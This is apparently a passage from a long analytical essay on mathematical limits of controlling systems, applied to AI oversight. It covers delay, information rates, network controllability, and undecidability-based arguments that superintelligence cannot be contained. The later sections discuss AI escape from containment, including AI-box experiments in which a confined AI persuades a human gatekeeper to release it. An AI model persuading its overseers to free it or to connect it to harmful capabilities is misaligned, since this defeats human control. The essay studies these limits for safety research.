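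The chances of failure must be conditional on survival so far. If the risk is a constant 1% a year, the chance, calculated at the start, of failing in the first year is 1%, in the second 0.99% and in the third 0.98%. The chances fall because the system may already have failed. They add up to 1, a finite total, even though the system has no chance of surviving forever.

To argue that the yearly risk never falls below a certain level, one needs a reason why it stays there. A positive estimate for next year isn't enough, because the estimate can keep falling as years pass without failure. Suppose people think it equally likely that a technology carries a constant risk of 1% a year and that it carries none. Their estimate for the first year is 0.5%. After 300 years without failure it is about 0.05%, because it has become much more likely that the technology carries no risk. The initial chance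 of surviving for ever is 50%, even though the estimated risk is positive every year.

The viability kernel can supply one. Suppose w is 0.9 or −0.9 with equal probability at every step. As shown above, the worst sequence of 19 disturbances makes the system fail from any safe state, whatever rule the controller follows. That sequence has a probability of 1 in 2^19, or about 1 in 524,000, so every run of 19 steps carries at least that much risk, and the system is certain to fail eventually. If w is 0.4 or −0.4 instead, the controller can prevent failure for ever if the system starts within 3 of zero. If it starts at 4, it has at least a 25% chance of surviving for ever, since two favourable disturbances in a row bring it to 2.68, and the controller can then keep it within 3.

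*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves a general version for systems that follow a fixed continuous rule, with disturbances that are independent and bounded and have some probability near every allowed value. Such a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe states contain a robust invariant set, which is a set that no allowed disturbance can push the system out of. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) reports a similar theorem about sets that a system never leaves once inside, but adds that the literature offered no method for computing them in continuous systems. Wu and colleagues compute a robust invariant set from only the system's equations and the limits on the disturbance, without knowing how likely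 each disturbance is. They then use samples to estimate how likely the system is to enter the set from outside.

The bound on the disturbance is essential. Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has no such bound. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that a system exposed to unbounded disturbances will leave any bounded set with probability 1, because a large enough disturbance will eventually push it out in one step. In the small example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. From any safe state and with any input, the chance that the next disturbance pushes x past 10 is at least about 1 in 10^2174. Because this positive lower bound is the same at every step, the system will eventually fail with probability 1.

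However, this result is of little use for predicting failure within any period that people care about. If the system starts at 0 and the controller cancels each departure as it arises, the system cannot fail until a disturbance larger than 0.83 occurs. The chance of at least one such disturbance in a trillion steps is below 1 in 10,000. If the noise could never exceed 0.83, failure would be impossible. A trillion measurements would probably not distinguish the two kinds of noise, yet the probability of surviving for ever is 0 if the noise can exceed 0.83 and 1 if it cannot.

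A claim about all future time can therefore depend entirely on events too rare for anyone to have observed. For this reason, *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) calculates the chance of leaving the safe set within a chosen number of steps. It adds that even with bounded disturbances, a guarantee for all time hides differences in risk. Ellen's practical horizon of hundreds of years also needs a finite calculation, which requires an estimate of the yearly risk and not only a proof that it is above zero.

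### Reversible and irreversible failure

These calculations treat entry into the unsafe set as final, but in practice some failures can be reversed. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic outcome as any state from which return to the desired states is impossible. Suppose harm in the small example began at a departure of 4 instead of 10. A departure of 4.5 would then be harmful, but full correction would reduce it to 4.4, 4.28, 4.14 and then 3.96, ending the harm after four steps. Above 5, the departure grows even with full correction, so any state there would be a catastrophe.

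This definition measures whether a loss is permanent but not how large it is. A war that killed millions would not count if the survivors could restore the conditions they wanted, while the extinction of one beetle species might. Whether a loss counts as permanent also depends on how people describe the desired states. After a deadly flood, a city can return to the desired states if they require only that it be habitable, but not if they require that the residents who drowned be alive.

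The deletion procedure also applies to irreversible failure. If the unsafe set is defined as the states from which no return is possible, the procedure finds the states from which the controller can stay out of that set forever. If harm begins at a departure of 4, the controller can prevent irreversible failure from every departure up to 5, including harmful ones.

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, combine both questions in a classification that they developed for managing the Earth's climate and ecosystems. They compare humanity to people in a boat on a river with sunny, desirable parts and dark, undesirable ones. The boat drifts with the current by default, and the crew can row against it where it is weak enough. The regions differ in where the current leads and in what rowing can achieve:

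| Region | Is the boat in the dark? | What the crew can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | No | Stop rowing and stay in the sun for ever |
| Glade | No | Row to a shelter without entering the dark |
| Lake | No | Stay in the sun by rowing again and again, or reach a shelter through the dark |
| Backwater | No | Stay in the sun by rowing again and again, but never reach a shelter |
| Other states upstream or downstream | Sometimes | Reach lasting safety, but only after some time in the dark |
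| Eddy | Sometimes | Keep returning to the sun, but never stay there |
| Abyss | Sometimes | Delay the final descent into a trench |
| Trench | Yes | Never return to the sun |

A state is upstream if the boat can reach a shelter from it, and downstream if the boat can reach a backwater but no shelter. The boat may pass from upstream to downstream, and on to the eddies, abysses and trenches, but it can never go back.

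Kittel and colleagues restate this classification in terms of the viability kernel. When only the default input is available, the kernel is the shelters. When all inputs are available, it also includes the glades, lakes and backwaters. States that are safe now but from which harm is unavoidable lie outside this larger kernel, and the classification separates them by whether the harm is permanent.

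Heitzig and colleagues use a simple model of the carbon cycle before industrialisation to give an example of harm that is unavoidable but temporary. In the model, management can halve the default rate at which people remove carbon from the land. For the values chosen, some desirable states still inevitably lead out of the desirable region. A typical trajectory crosses the limit set for the climate and then the limit for the biosphere, but later returns to a shelter. Because the values are largely arbitrary, the example shows that such states can exist, not that the Earth was ever in one.

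When harm begins at 10, the small example has no shelter, because even a tiny departure grows without input. Departures below 5 form a backwater, those from 5 to 10 form an abyss, and those beyond 10 form a trench. Exactly 5 belongs to the abyss because Heitzig and colleagues allow for tiny errors, and the smallest outward push from 5 makes failure unavoidable. Human extinction would be a trench, so Ellen is in effect claiming that a world with self-sustaining AI is in an abyss.

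Such a world might instead be a backwater, a less extreme case in which people could remain safe but would have to keep controlling AI forever. Heitzig and colleagues describe a possible example, a "machine world" where humanity controls nature in every detail but has changed the ecosystem so much that it can never return to a condition that needs no management.

Whether a system in a backwater stays safe depends on how long control lapses. If the controller in the small example stops acting when the departure is 0.5, it can still recover if it resumes after 12 steps, but not after 13. From a departure of 3, it can miss only two steps. If the yearly chance of too long a lapse never falls below some fixed positive level, failure is eventually certain. In a shelter, a lapse does no harm, although a large enough shock still could.

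People in a lake could escape this risk by passing through harm once. Heitzig and colleagues call this choice the lake dilemma. Suppose the passage carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and staying carries 0.5% a year. Staying is safer for the first 21 years, but its accumulated risk is higher from the 22nd year onwards. Kittel and colleagues add that in some lakes the choice has a deadline, after which the current carries people out of the lake.

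Some engineering methods avoid computing the kernel by relying on a shelter. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one for robots that learn by trial and error. Before each small step, a program takes the robot's intended move and adds a complete emergency manoeuvre that ends in an "invariably safe state", such as a full stop. It then checks whether the robot could touch an obstacle during this sequence, wherever the obstacles might move. If no contact is possible, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the last emergency manoeuvre that passed the check. A robot that starts in an invariably safe state therefore always has a safe way to stop. A mechanism that replaces unsafe actions in this way is called a safety filter. Thumm and colleagues report no safety violations in their tests, which included a task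 where a robot worked alongside a person.

This method requires a safe resting state that the system can reach from its current state. A robot arm has one, because it can usually stop without hurting anybody. But if an AI system balanced supply and demand on a power grid, switching it off might cause a blackout. Its operators would first have to create a safe resting state, for example by keeping enough trained staff and manual equipment to run the grid without the AI.

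## Limits set by delay, information and points of intervention

The controller in the small example has so far known the departure x exactly and acted on it at once. People who oversee an AI system usually learn of problems late and from incomplete reports, and they can act on only a few parts of the system. Engineers and mathematicians have proved limits on control under each of these conditions. To apply one of these limits to a particular AI system, someone would have to measure the quantities in the theorem and check that its assumptions roughly hold.

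### Delay

Suppose that in x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) every input takes effect four steps late, no input is already under way at the start, and there is no disturbance. The departure then grows by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, before the first correction takes effect. Full correction can hold it only if it is at most 5 at that point, so the largest initial departure from which the controller can prevent harm falls from 5 to 5/1.2⁴, or about 2.4. A departure of 3 would be easy to correct without the delay, but with the delay it grows to about 6.2, and no input can then stop it.

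Disturbances make delay more harmful, because the controller has to choose each input without information about the disturbances that occur during the delay. If disturbances can be as large as 0.3, the four-step delay shrinks the range of safe departures from 3.5 to about 0.9. The controller can guarantee safety from some starting states against disturbances of up to 0.83 without delay, but only up to 0.40 with it.

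The effect of a delay depends on how fast the harm grows. A departure that grows by 20% per step doubles in just under four steps. At 2% per step, it would grow by only 8% in the same time. If the harmful condition is a change in air temperature, it may take years to double, however fast the machines compute. The fact that people think more slowly than computers is therefore not enough to show that they will act too late. One would have to measure how fast the condition grows, how large it is when people can first detect it, and how long they take to decide and act. For a retraining loop, Hardt's comparison of two successive retrainings would give the growth factor.

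A safety filter that ignores delay can intervene too late. The car in the previous section, travelling at 20 metres per second, needs 25 metres to stop and has 40. If the brakes respond one second late, it needs 45. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends a kind of safety filter called a shield to systems whose observations arrive late, and tests it in a grid world and a driving simulator. When observations arrive late, the shield should approve an action only if it is safe from every state the system could have reached since the last observation. This requires a model that puts an upper bound on how much the system can change in that time. Engineers can write one for a car and a pedestrian, but writing one for an AI agent with internet access is much harder.

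### Fast instability and slow controllers

Balancing a stick on one's palm shows how delay and instability interact. In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) points out that a long stick is easy to balance, a shorter one harder and a very short one impossible. If all the mass is at the top of a stick of length L, a small tilt grows with time t like e^(pt), where p = √(g/L) and g is the acceleration of gravity. The growth rate p is 3.1 per second for a 1-metre stick and 9.9 per second for a 10-centimetre one.

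Stein explains the difficulty with a theorem by the engineer Hendrik Bode. The sensitivity s(ω) is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. Feedback helps where s is below 1 and does harm where it is above 1. For a linear system with one input and one output,

∫ ln |s(ω)| dω = π · (sum of the growth rates of the unstable parts),

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero up. This holds for every controller that stabilises the system, provided that neither the system nor the controller responds to arbitrarily fast changes. In a stable system the total is zero, so a controller that suppresses some disturbances must amplify others. In an unstable system, the amplification has to outweigh the suppression.

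Real equipment responds predictably only up to some frequency Ω, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, so a controller cannot make the amplification negligible by spreading it over an unlimited range of frequencies. Even if the controller spreads it evenly up to Ω, s is about e^(πp/Ω). Stein puts Ω for a person at 10 to 15 radians per second. If Ω is 12, s is 2.3 for a stick of 1 metre, 4.5 for 30 centimetres and 13 for 10 centimetres. At such high values, a small imperfection in the person's movements is enough to make the stick fall.

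The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, operated near the limit. Its growth rate reached 6 per second in some flight conditions. Its available bandwidth was only about 40 radians per second, because its fuselage bent and its computers could update commands only 80 times a second. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, but the X-29's was less than seven times. Stein calculates that no controller with the required performance could have brought the peak sensitivity below about 1.75, which was too high for the usual military safety margins. Several teams tried to meet those margins and realised only late that nobody could. The aircraft was still controllable, though with little room for error, and completed 374 test flights without incident under a special exemption.

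An instability can be slow enough to manage and still cause disaster if the control inputs are too weak. Stein estimates that the final power rise at Chernobyl in 1986 had a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, similar to that of a stick about 3 metres long balanced upright. The control system inserted the available control rods at full speed, but they moved too slowly and had too little effect. According to Stein, the automatic shutdown would have had time to save the plant, but the operators had disabled it.

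To apply Bode's theorem to an AI system, researchers would need a roughly linear model of its behaviour near normal operation, the growth rates of its unstable parts, and the fastest changes its overseers can reliably respond to. The theorem would then give the least amount by which the overseers' corrections must amplify some disturbances, but it would not show that those disturbances lead to harm.

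### How much information a controller needs

A controller often needs very little information. Suppose it knows only that x lies between −2 and 2, a range 4 wide, and that there is no disturbance. The range grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, and the controller's inputs can shift it but not narrow it. One yes-or-no answer, such as whether x is positive, supplies one bit and halves the range. With an answer every three steps, the range grows to 6.9 and then halves to 3.5, so the uncertainty shrinks over time. With an answer every four steps, it grows to 8.3 and then halves to 4.1, so the uncertainty slowly increases.

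The data-rate theorem gives the exact threshold for stabilising a linear system. The controller must receive more bits per step than the sum of the base-2 logarithms of all the system's growth factors above 1. In the small example, the threshold is log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits per step, which is between one bit every four steps and one every three. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits general versions of the theorem to Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, and versions for noisy systems to researchers including Nair and Evans.

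Variables that shrink on their own add nothing to the sum. A system with a million variables, only one of which grows by 20% per step, has the same threshold as the small example, 0.26 bits per step. If a thousand independent variables grew at that rate, the threshold would be 263 bits per step, about as much information as in a short sentence. The requirement therefore depends on how many parts of the system grow and how fast, not on the system's overall complexity.

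Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, study a controller that receives one symbol per step from a fixed list. For a growth factor of 1.2, two symbols are enough to stabilize the system. Suppose disturbances can be as large as 0.4 and the controller learns only whether x is positive or negative. It applies −0.6 if x is positive and 0.6 if it is negative. If x starts within 1 of zero, growth and the correction together leave it within 0.6 of zero, and the disturbance can then move it no further than 1 from zero. The controller can therefore keep x within 1 of zero forever. With exact measurements it could keep x within 0.4, so knowing only the sign makes control less precise but not unsafe.

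When disturbances have no upper limit, a fixed rule like this eventually fails. Kostina and colleagues' controller also checks from time to time whether x has left the expected range and, if so, searches larger and larger ranges until it finds x. This keeps the average departure bounded, assuming inputs can be as large as necessary, but it does not prevent occasional large departures. In the small example, the controller could not bring x back from a departure above 5, even after finding x.

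The requirement is higher when messages can be lost. Okano and Ishii (2012), in *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels*, report that the tolerable share of lost messages also depends on the growth factors. In the small example, x² grows by a factor of 1.44 each time a message is lost. If inputs are unlimited and each message that arrives lets the controller cancel the departure, the average of x² stays bounded as long as fewer than 1/1.44, or 69%, of messages are lost.

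Wrong messages are worse than missing ones, because the controller acts on them and the resulting error grows until a later message corrects it. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that for many noisy channels, the probability of a departure larger than m falls no faster than a power of m, however good the controller is. Doubling m might divide the probability by 8, whereas under a bell curve the probability would soon become negligible as m grew. A system can therefore behave well on average and still occasionally enter an unsafe set far from its usual states.

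Also, only information about the growing variables counts toward the theorem's threshold. An AI developer may store gigabytes of logs every day, but they supply no useful bits if nothing in them depends on a growing variable. To apply the theorem, researchers would have to identify the growing variables, test how accurately the overseers' reports reflect them, and know their growth factors at least approximately. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies how much information a controller needs when the system's parameters are known only within certain bounds.

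### What measurement adds to control

Another theorem measures what a controller gains by observing the system. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely states have 2. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove that for a single action

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is the entropy a controller can remove from the system if it measures the state first. ΔH_open is the most it can remove without measuring the state, and I(X;C) is the number of bits the measurement provides about the state.

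In their simplest example, a system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can either leave it alone or switch it to the other state. Without a measurement, neither action reduces the uncertainty. With a perfect measurement, the controller switches the system only when it is in state 1, so the system always ends in state 0, which removes 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies about 0.53 bits of information, and the controller removes the same amount of entropy. But if the controller had an action that reset the system to 0 from either state, it would need no measurement. A reliable off switch works the same way, if switching off is safe.

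Touchette and Lloyd summarise the result as each measured bit removing at most one extra bit of entropy. This is true only under a careful definition of ΔH_open. Suppose a system has four equally likely states and the controller has two actions:

| Action | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 | From state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Without a measurement, either action reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A one-bit measurement shows whether the system is in the first two states or the last two, so the controller can choose the action that takes both of those states to state 1, which reduces the entropy to zero. With one bit of measurement, the controller therefore removes 1.5 bits more than it could without measuring. The inequality still holds because, as Touchette and Lloyd explain in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control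 systems*, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without measurement from any initial distribution, not just the actual one. Action A removes 1 bit if the system is equally likely to be in state 1 or 2, so adding the one bit of measurement gives a limit of 2 bits.

The inequality covers one action and is difficult to extend to a long interaction. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version very weak because it omits the controller's memory of earlier measurements and may fail for some strategies.

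Entropy is also a poor measure of safety. In the small example, a departure certain to be 20 is harmful but has zero entropy, while one that could be anywhere between −3 and 3 is safe but has much more entropy. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy. To use their bound for AI safety, one would have to show that avoiding harm requires reducing uncertainty by a certain amount, and that no available combination of actions and measurements can reduce it that much.

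### Does a controller have to be as complex as the system?

The idea that it does usually goes back to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby and his law of requisite variety, which he set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose a controller faces eight possible disturbances and has two responses, and that under each response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes:

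| Response | Disturbances 1, 2, 3, 4 lead to | Disturbances 5, 6, 7, 8 lead to |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outcomes a, b, c, d | Outcomes e, f, g, h |
| B | Outcomes e, f, g, h | Outcomes a, b, c, d |

Under any rule, the controller must use the same response for at least four disturbances, and these produce at least four different outcomes. It can keep the number of different outcomes to this minimum of four by using A for disturbances 1 to 4 and B for the rest.

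If outcomes a to d are all acceptable, this controller succeeds every time with only a quarter as many responses as disturbances. If only outcome a is acceptable, it would need eight responses. In general, the number of responses multiplied by the number of acceptable outcomes must be at least the number of disturbances. Meeting this requirement does not guarantee success, because the responses also have to lead to acceptable outcomes.

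The law therefore does not show that a controller must match the complexity of what it controls. The controller that knew only whether x was positive could handle infinitely many possible disturbances with two inputs because every value of x within 1 of zero was acceptable.

The condition that different disturbances lead to different outcomes also often fails in practice. A garden fence is much simpler than a dog, but it keeps the dog in because almost everything the dog does leads to the same outcome. It stops working if the dog learns to dig. A few countermeasures could likewise be enough for an AI system if they cover every action that could cause serious harm. Showing that they do is hard if the AI can find actions its developers have not thought of, but the AI's complexity alone does not make it hard.

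Chin and colleagues list requisite variety as one of four conditions for being in control, alongside the ability to set goals, a working control loop and sufficient alignment of goals. They use the term more broadly than Ashby, who counted the responses available to a controller. Their version includes how much physical power the controller has, how often it can intervene and whether it uses the power available. These are useful to measure, but Ashby's formula does not combine them into a single threshold.

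### What the good regulator theorem proves

A related claim is that a controller must contain a model of the system. Its usual source is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), but their theorem is much narrower than the title. It concerns a regulator that responds to events in a system, where the event and the response together determine an outcome. The events have fixed probabilities, and the best regulator is the one that minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

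The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds differently to the same event. If two of those responses led to different outcomes, the regulator could favor the response whose outcome was more likely. That would make the outcome probabilities more unequal and lower their entropy, so the original regulator could not have been the best. In a best regulator, all responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of them doesn't change the outcome, so the simplest best regulator always gives the same response to the same event.

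Conant and Ashby call this a model because the regulator's responses are a function of the system's events. The controller with two responses in the table above is therefore a model of eight disturbances, although it distinguishes only two groups of them. If one response were best for every event, a valve stuck in that position would also count as a model. Conant and Ashby note that some best regulators are not models, but they describe these as unnecessarily complex. The theorem also doesn't require a good outcome, since a regulator that produced the same disaster every time would reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero.

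*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) tries to prove a result closer to the title of Conant and Ashby's paper. It points out that a regulator can satisfy their theorem without reconstructing the system's variables internally, then gives a condition, involving an information bottleneck, under which the best minimal regulator must reconstruct them. Suppose a regulator has to store a short summary of what it has seen before it learns which of many tasks it will face. It must keep whatever any of those tasks might require, which can amount to a full set of probabilities for the system's state. If it knew the task in advance, it could store much less.

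*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the original theorem does not generalise easily. The paper instead proves that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. This result applies much more widely than the original theorem, but the model may exist only in the observer's description.

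None of these theorems implies that people would need a detailed simulation of an AI to keep it from causing harm. Proving this would require specifying the harm, the available responses and the information people receive, then showing that every successful rule for choosing responses depends on details that only such a simulation could supply.

### Where to intervene

Even a controller with plenty of time and information may be able to act on only a few parts of a system. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of Complex Networks*, ask how many parts need their own input for full control. They represent the parts as nodes and draw an arrow from one node to another if the first influences the second. They assume that the dynamics are linear and the arrows are known, but the arrows can have almost any strengths.

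The method finds the largest set of arrows in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Each node that none of these arrows points to needs its own input. If there are no such nodes, a single input is enough. A chain of ten nodes, each influencing the next, needs only one input, at the start. A hub that influences nine other nodes needs nine inputs, because only one of its arrows can be in the set. The hub cannot steer the other nodes separately, just as the operator in an earlier section could not steer two identical agents separately when only one correction could be sent to both.

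The number of inputs needed varied widely between real networks. Some networks of genes that regulate each other needed inputs at about 80% of their nodes. Some small social networks needed only a few inputs, so in principle a few people could steer everyone else in them.

In *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012) object that these numbers depend on an unrealistic assumption about the nodes. They point out that a node's next value usually depends on its current one. For example, a person's opinion tends to persist, and a warm object cools gradually. This dependence gives every node an arrow from itself, so one input signal is enough, although it may have to reach several nodes directly. In the example with the hub, one input at the hub could steer all nine other nodes if their values faded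 at different rates, so the network would need one input instead of nine.

Neither number measures whether control is practical. In the earlier example, one shared input was enough in principle to control two copies of an agent with slightly different growth factors, but it had to be hundreds of times larger than the departures it corrected. Long chains can also require large inputs. If each node in a chain of ten takes on a tenth of the previous node's value, moving the last node by 1 requires an input of a billion at the first. Adding a second input at the sixth node reduces the required input to 10,000.

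Engineers often measure the effort needed to steer a system as control energy, the sum of the squared inputs. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2014), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, prove that in stable networks with symmetric links and a fixed number of controlled nodes, the energy needed to reach the hardest target states grows exponentially with the total number of nodes. If the controlled nodes are instead a fixed share of the total, the energy need not grow in some networks.

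These are requirements for full control. For safety, the controller may only need to stop the growing parts, which may take far fewer inputs and much less effort.

To apply these results to a group of AI agents, researchers would need to know which agents influence which others, how strongly, and how each behaves on its own. Ko and Geiping's debates between pairs of models provide a little of this information, since they show that some models influence their partners more than others do. Researchers would also need to know which harmful behaviours grow, and how strong a correction the operators can apply.

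The operators may also be able to change the network itself, which these theorems treat as fixed. If a harmful action spreads among a thousand agents through a shared message board, steering each agent may be impractical, but closing the board would remove the connections between them in one intervention. Closing it would not stop agents that had already adopted the action or would have chosen it independently.

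## Whether an unsafe outcome can be ruled out by computation

A safe course of action can exist even if nobody can find it or prove it safe. In the small example, x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), both tasks are easy. If x starts between −5 and 5, the rule u = −0.2·x keeps x at its starting value forever, because 1.2·x − 0.2·x = x. For many other systems, mathematicians have shown that no general procedure can tell safe starting states from unsafe ones. These results limit what people can work out in advance, but they don't change which inputs would keep a system safe.

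### How two numbers can imitate a computer

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a finite list of instructions. One instruction might be to write a 2, move one place to the right and switch to mode 2 whenever the machine is in mode 1 and reads a 1. With enough tape and time, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a real computer can.

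The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly in every case. If a program could, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code to predict whether it will stop, and then does the opposite. The prediction would therefore be wrong.

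A system with two variables can act as a Turing machine. The decimal digits of x represent the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first, and the digits of y represent the symbol under the head followed by those to its right. If the tape reads 2, 1, 1, 2 and the head is on the third symbol, x and y are both 0.12. The instruction above then changes x to (x + 2)/10, or 0.212, and y to 10y − 1, or 0.2. A whole number added to x records the mode, so x lies between 1 and 2 in mode 1. The formula for the next step depends only on the mode and the first digits of x and y, so it is linear within each region of the plane. If mode 9 means "stop", the machine stops exactly when x enters the range from 9 to 10. A general method for deciding whether such systems ever enter a given region would therefore solve the halting problem.

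Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994) proved in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* that piecewise-linear rules with two variables can carry out any computation. Researchers already knew that some recurrent neural networks, which are piecewise-linear rules with many more variables, can do this. *Classical billiards can compute* (2025) shows that a ball bouncing between fixed walls can also carry out any computation, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether the ball's path ever repeats.

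Convergence raises the same difficulty. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide, for every linear system whose variables stop at fixed upper and lower limits, whether all its trajectories converge. Ellen's convergence claim therefore needs an argument about the particular system, just as a claim of safety does. *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 1999) covers systems that follow one linear rule in half of the state space and another in the other half. It shows that basic questions about their stability and controllability are either undecidable or NP-hard. No known method for solving an NP-hard problem stays fast as the problem grows. *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (2000), by the same two researchers, introduced control engineers to this kind of difficulty.

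The question is easier to settle for purely linear systems. According to *Decidability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, an algorithm can always decide whether such a system gets from one given state to another. When the paper appeared, it was not yet known whether an algorithm could also decide if the system ever reaches a given flat surface.

The two-number computer needs perfect precision. Each move to the right multiplies y by 10, so an error in the twelfth decimal place reaches the first after eleven moves. Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, therefore ask how much computing power such systems keep under tiny disturbances. Digital computers protect their symbols from small errors, but their memory is finite. A computer with finite memory and no new input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself for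 ever. In principle, running it long enough always shows which happens. But Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so the answer could take far too long to be useful.

### Rice's theorem and the case against containment

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

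No program can always tell whether another program will print the recipe for a poison. Given any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I, discards its output and then prints the recipe. The new program prints the recipe exactly if T stops on I, so a program that could always recognise recipe-printing programs could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem doesn't cover the length of a program or whether it stops within 100 steps on a given input, both of which are easy to check.

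Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use a similar construction for AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; later version published in a journal in 2021). They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Their program HaltHarm runs a program T on an input I in isolation and then performs an action that harms people. HaltHarm does harm exactly if T stops, so no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it does harm. They then assume that a superintelligence can run any program and that its instructions include at least one that harms people, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it.

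Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and launches a missile if it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody can say whether the program would ever launch the missile. But its operator can still make it safe by disconnecting it from the missile. The argument rules out a strategy that blocks all harmful actions and no harmless ones, but not one that also blocks some harmless actions, such as a filter that stops everything it can't prove to be safe.

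Alfonseca and colleagues reject restrictions of this kind because people want superintelligence for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, which they think are too broad for existing methods of verification. They may be right, but their claim is about how much usefulness people would have to give up, which computability theory doesn't measure. They also acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, but doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

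The assumption that the machine has a harmful instruction available matters as much as its computing power. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it can't launch a missile unless somebody connects it to one. A superintelligence might persuade somebody to do that. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) cites five experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him, succeeding in three. The risk of such persuasion is a serious reason to doubt containment, but it comes from human psychology and would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

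Fox also objects that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to containment, because containment depends partly on how a program works. A program might write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer, and anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. Fox concludes that it remains open whether containment is decidable. However, HaltHarm uses the halting problem directly and doesn't need Rice's theorem. The same construction would work for Fox's definition if T can run without revealing any secrets. Fox also expects containment to be undecidable. He adds that intelligent machines are physical devices and so can't escape the limits of computation. A superintelligence would therefore have no general method for checking its own successors either.

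### From undecidability to uncontrollability

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes more broadly that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also cover easier cases. But easier cases may be solvable even if the hardest is not, and he grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. He expects that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, but that is a forecast about what people will build.

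Yampolskiy also argues that partial safety doesn't count as safety when human existence is at stake. But a small risk of extinction is much better than a large one, and the earlier calculations of long-term risk showed that a system can have some risk every year and still have a 98% chance of surviving forever.

His formal proof of uncontrollability relies on orders that refer to themselves, such as Haider's example "Disobey this order", which an AI can't obey without disobeying. Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that the proof covers only explicit control, where the AI takes orders literally, and that the same reasoning would show that nobody can control another person or even themselves. Failing to carry out a paradoxical order harms nobody, so the proof has little bearing on whether people can keep AI from making the planet uninhabitable.

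*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) also uses the halting problem to argue that perfect alignment is unattainable. It suggests using many AI agents with different aims to keep each other in check. In its experiments, language models discussed ten ethical topics while some participants tried to change the others' opinions. Openly available models changed their positions more often than proprietary ones. The experiments measured shifts of opinion, so they don't show whether a mixture of disagreeing agents would prevent harm.

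### Proofs about particular systems

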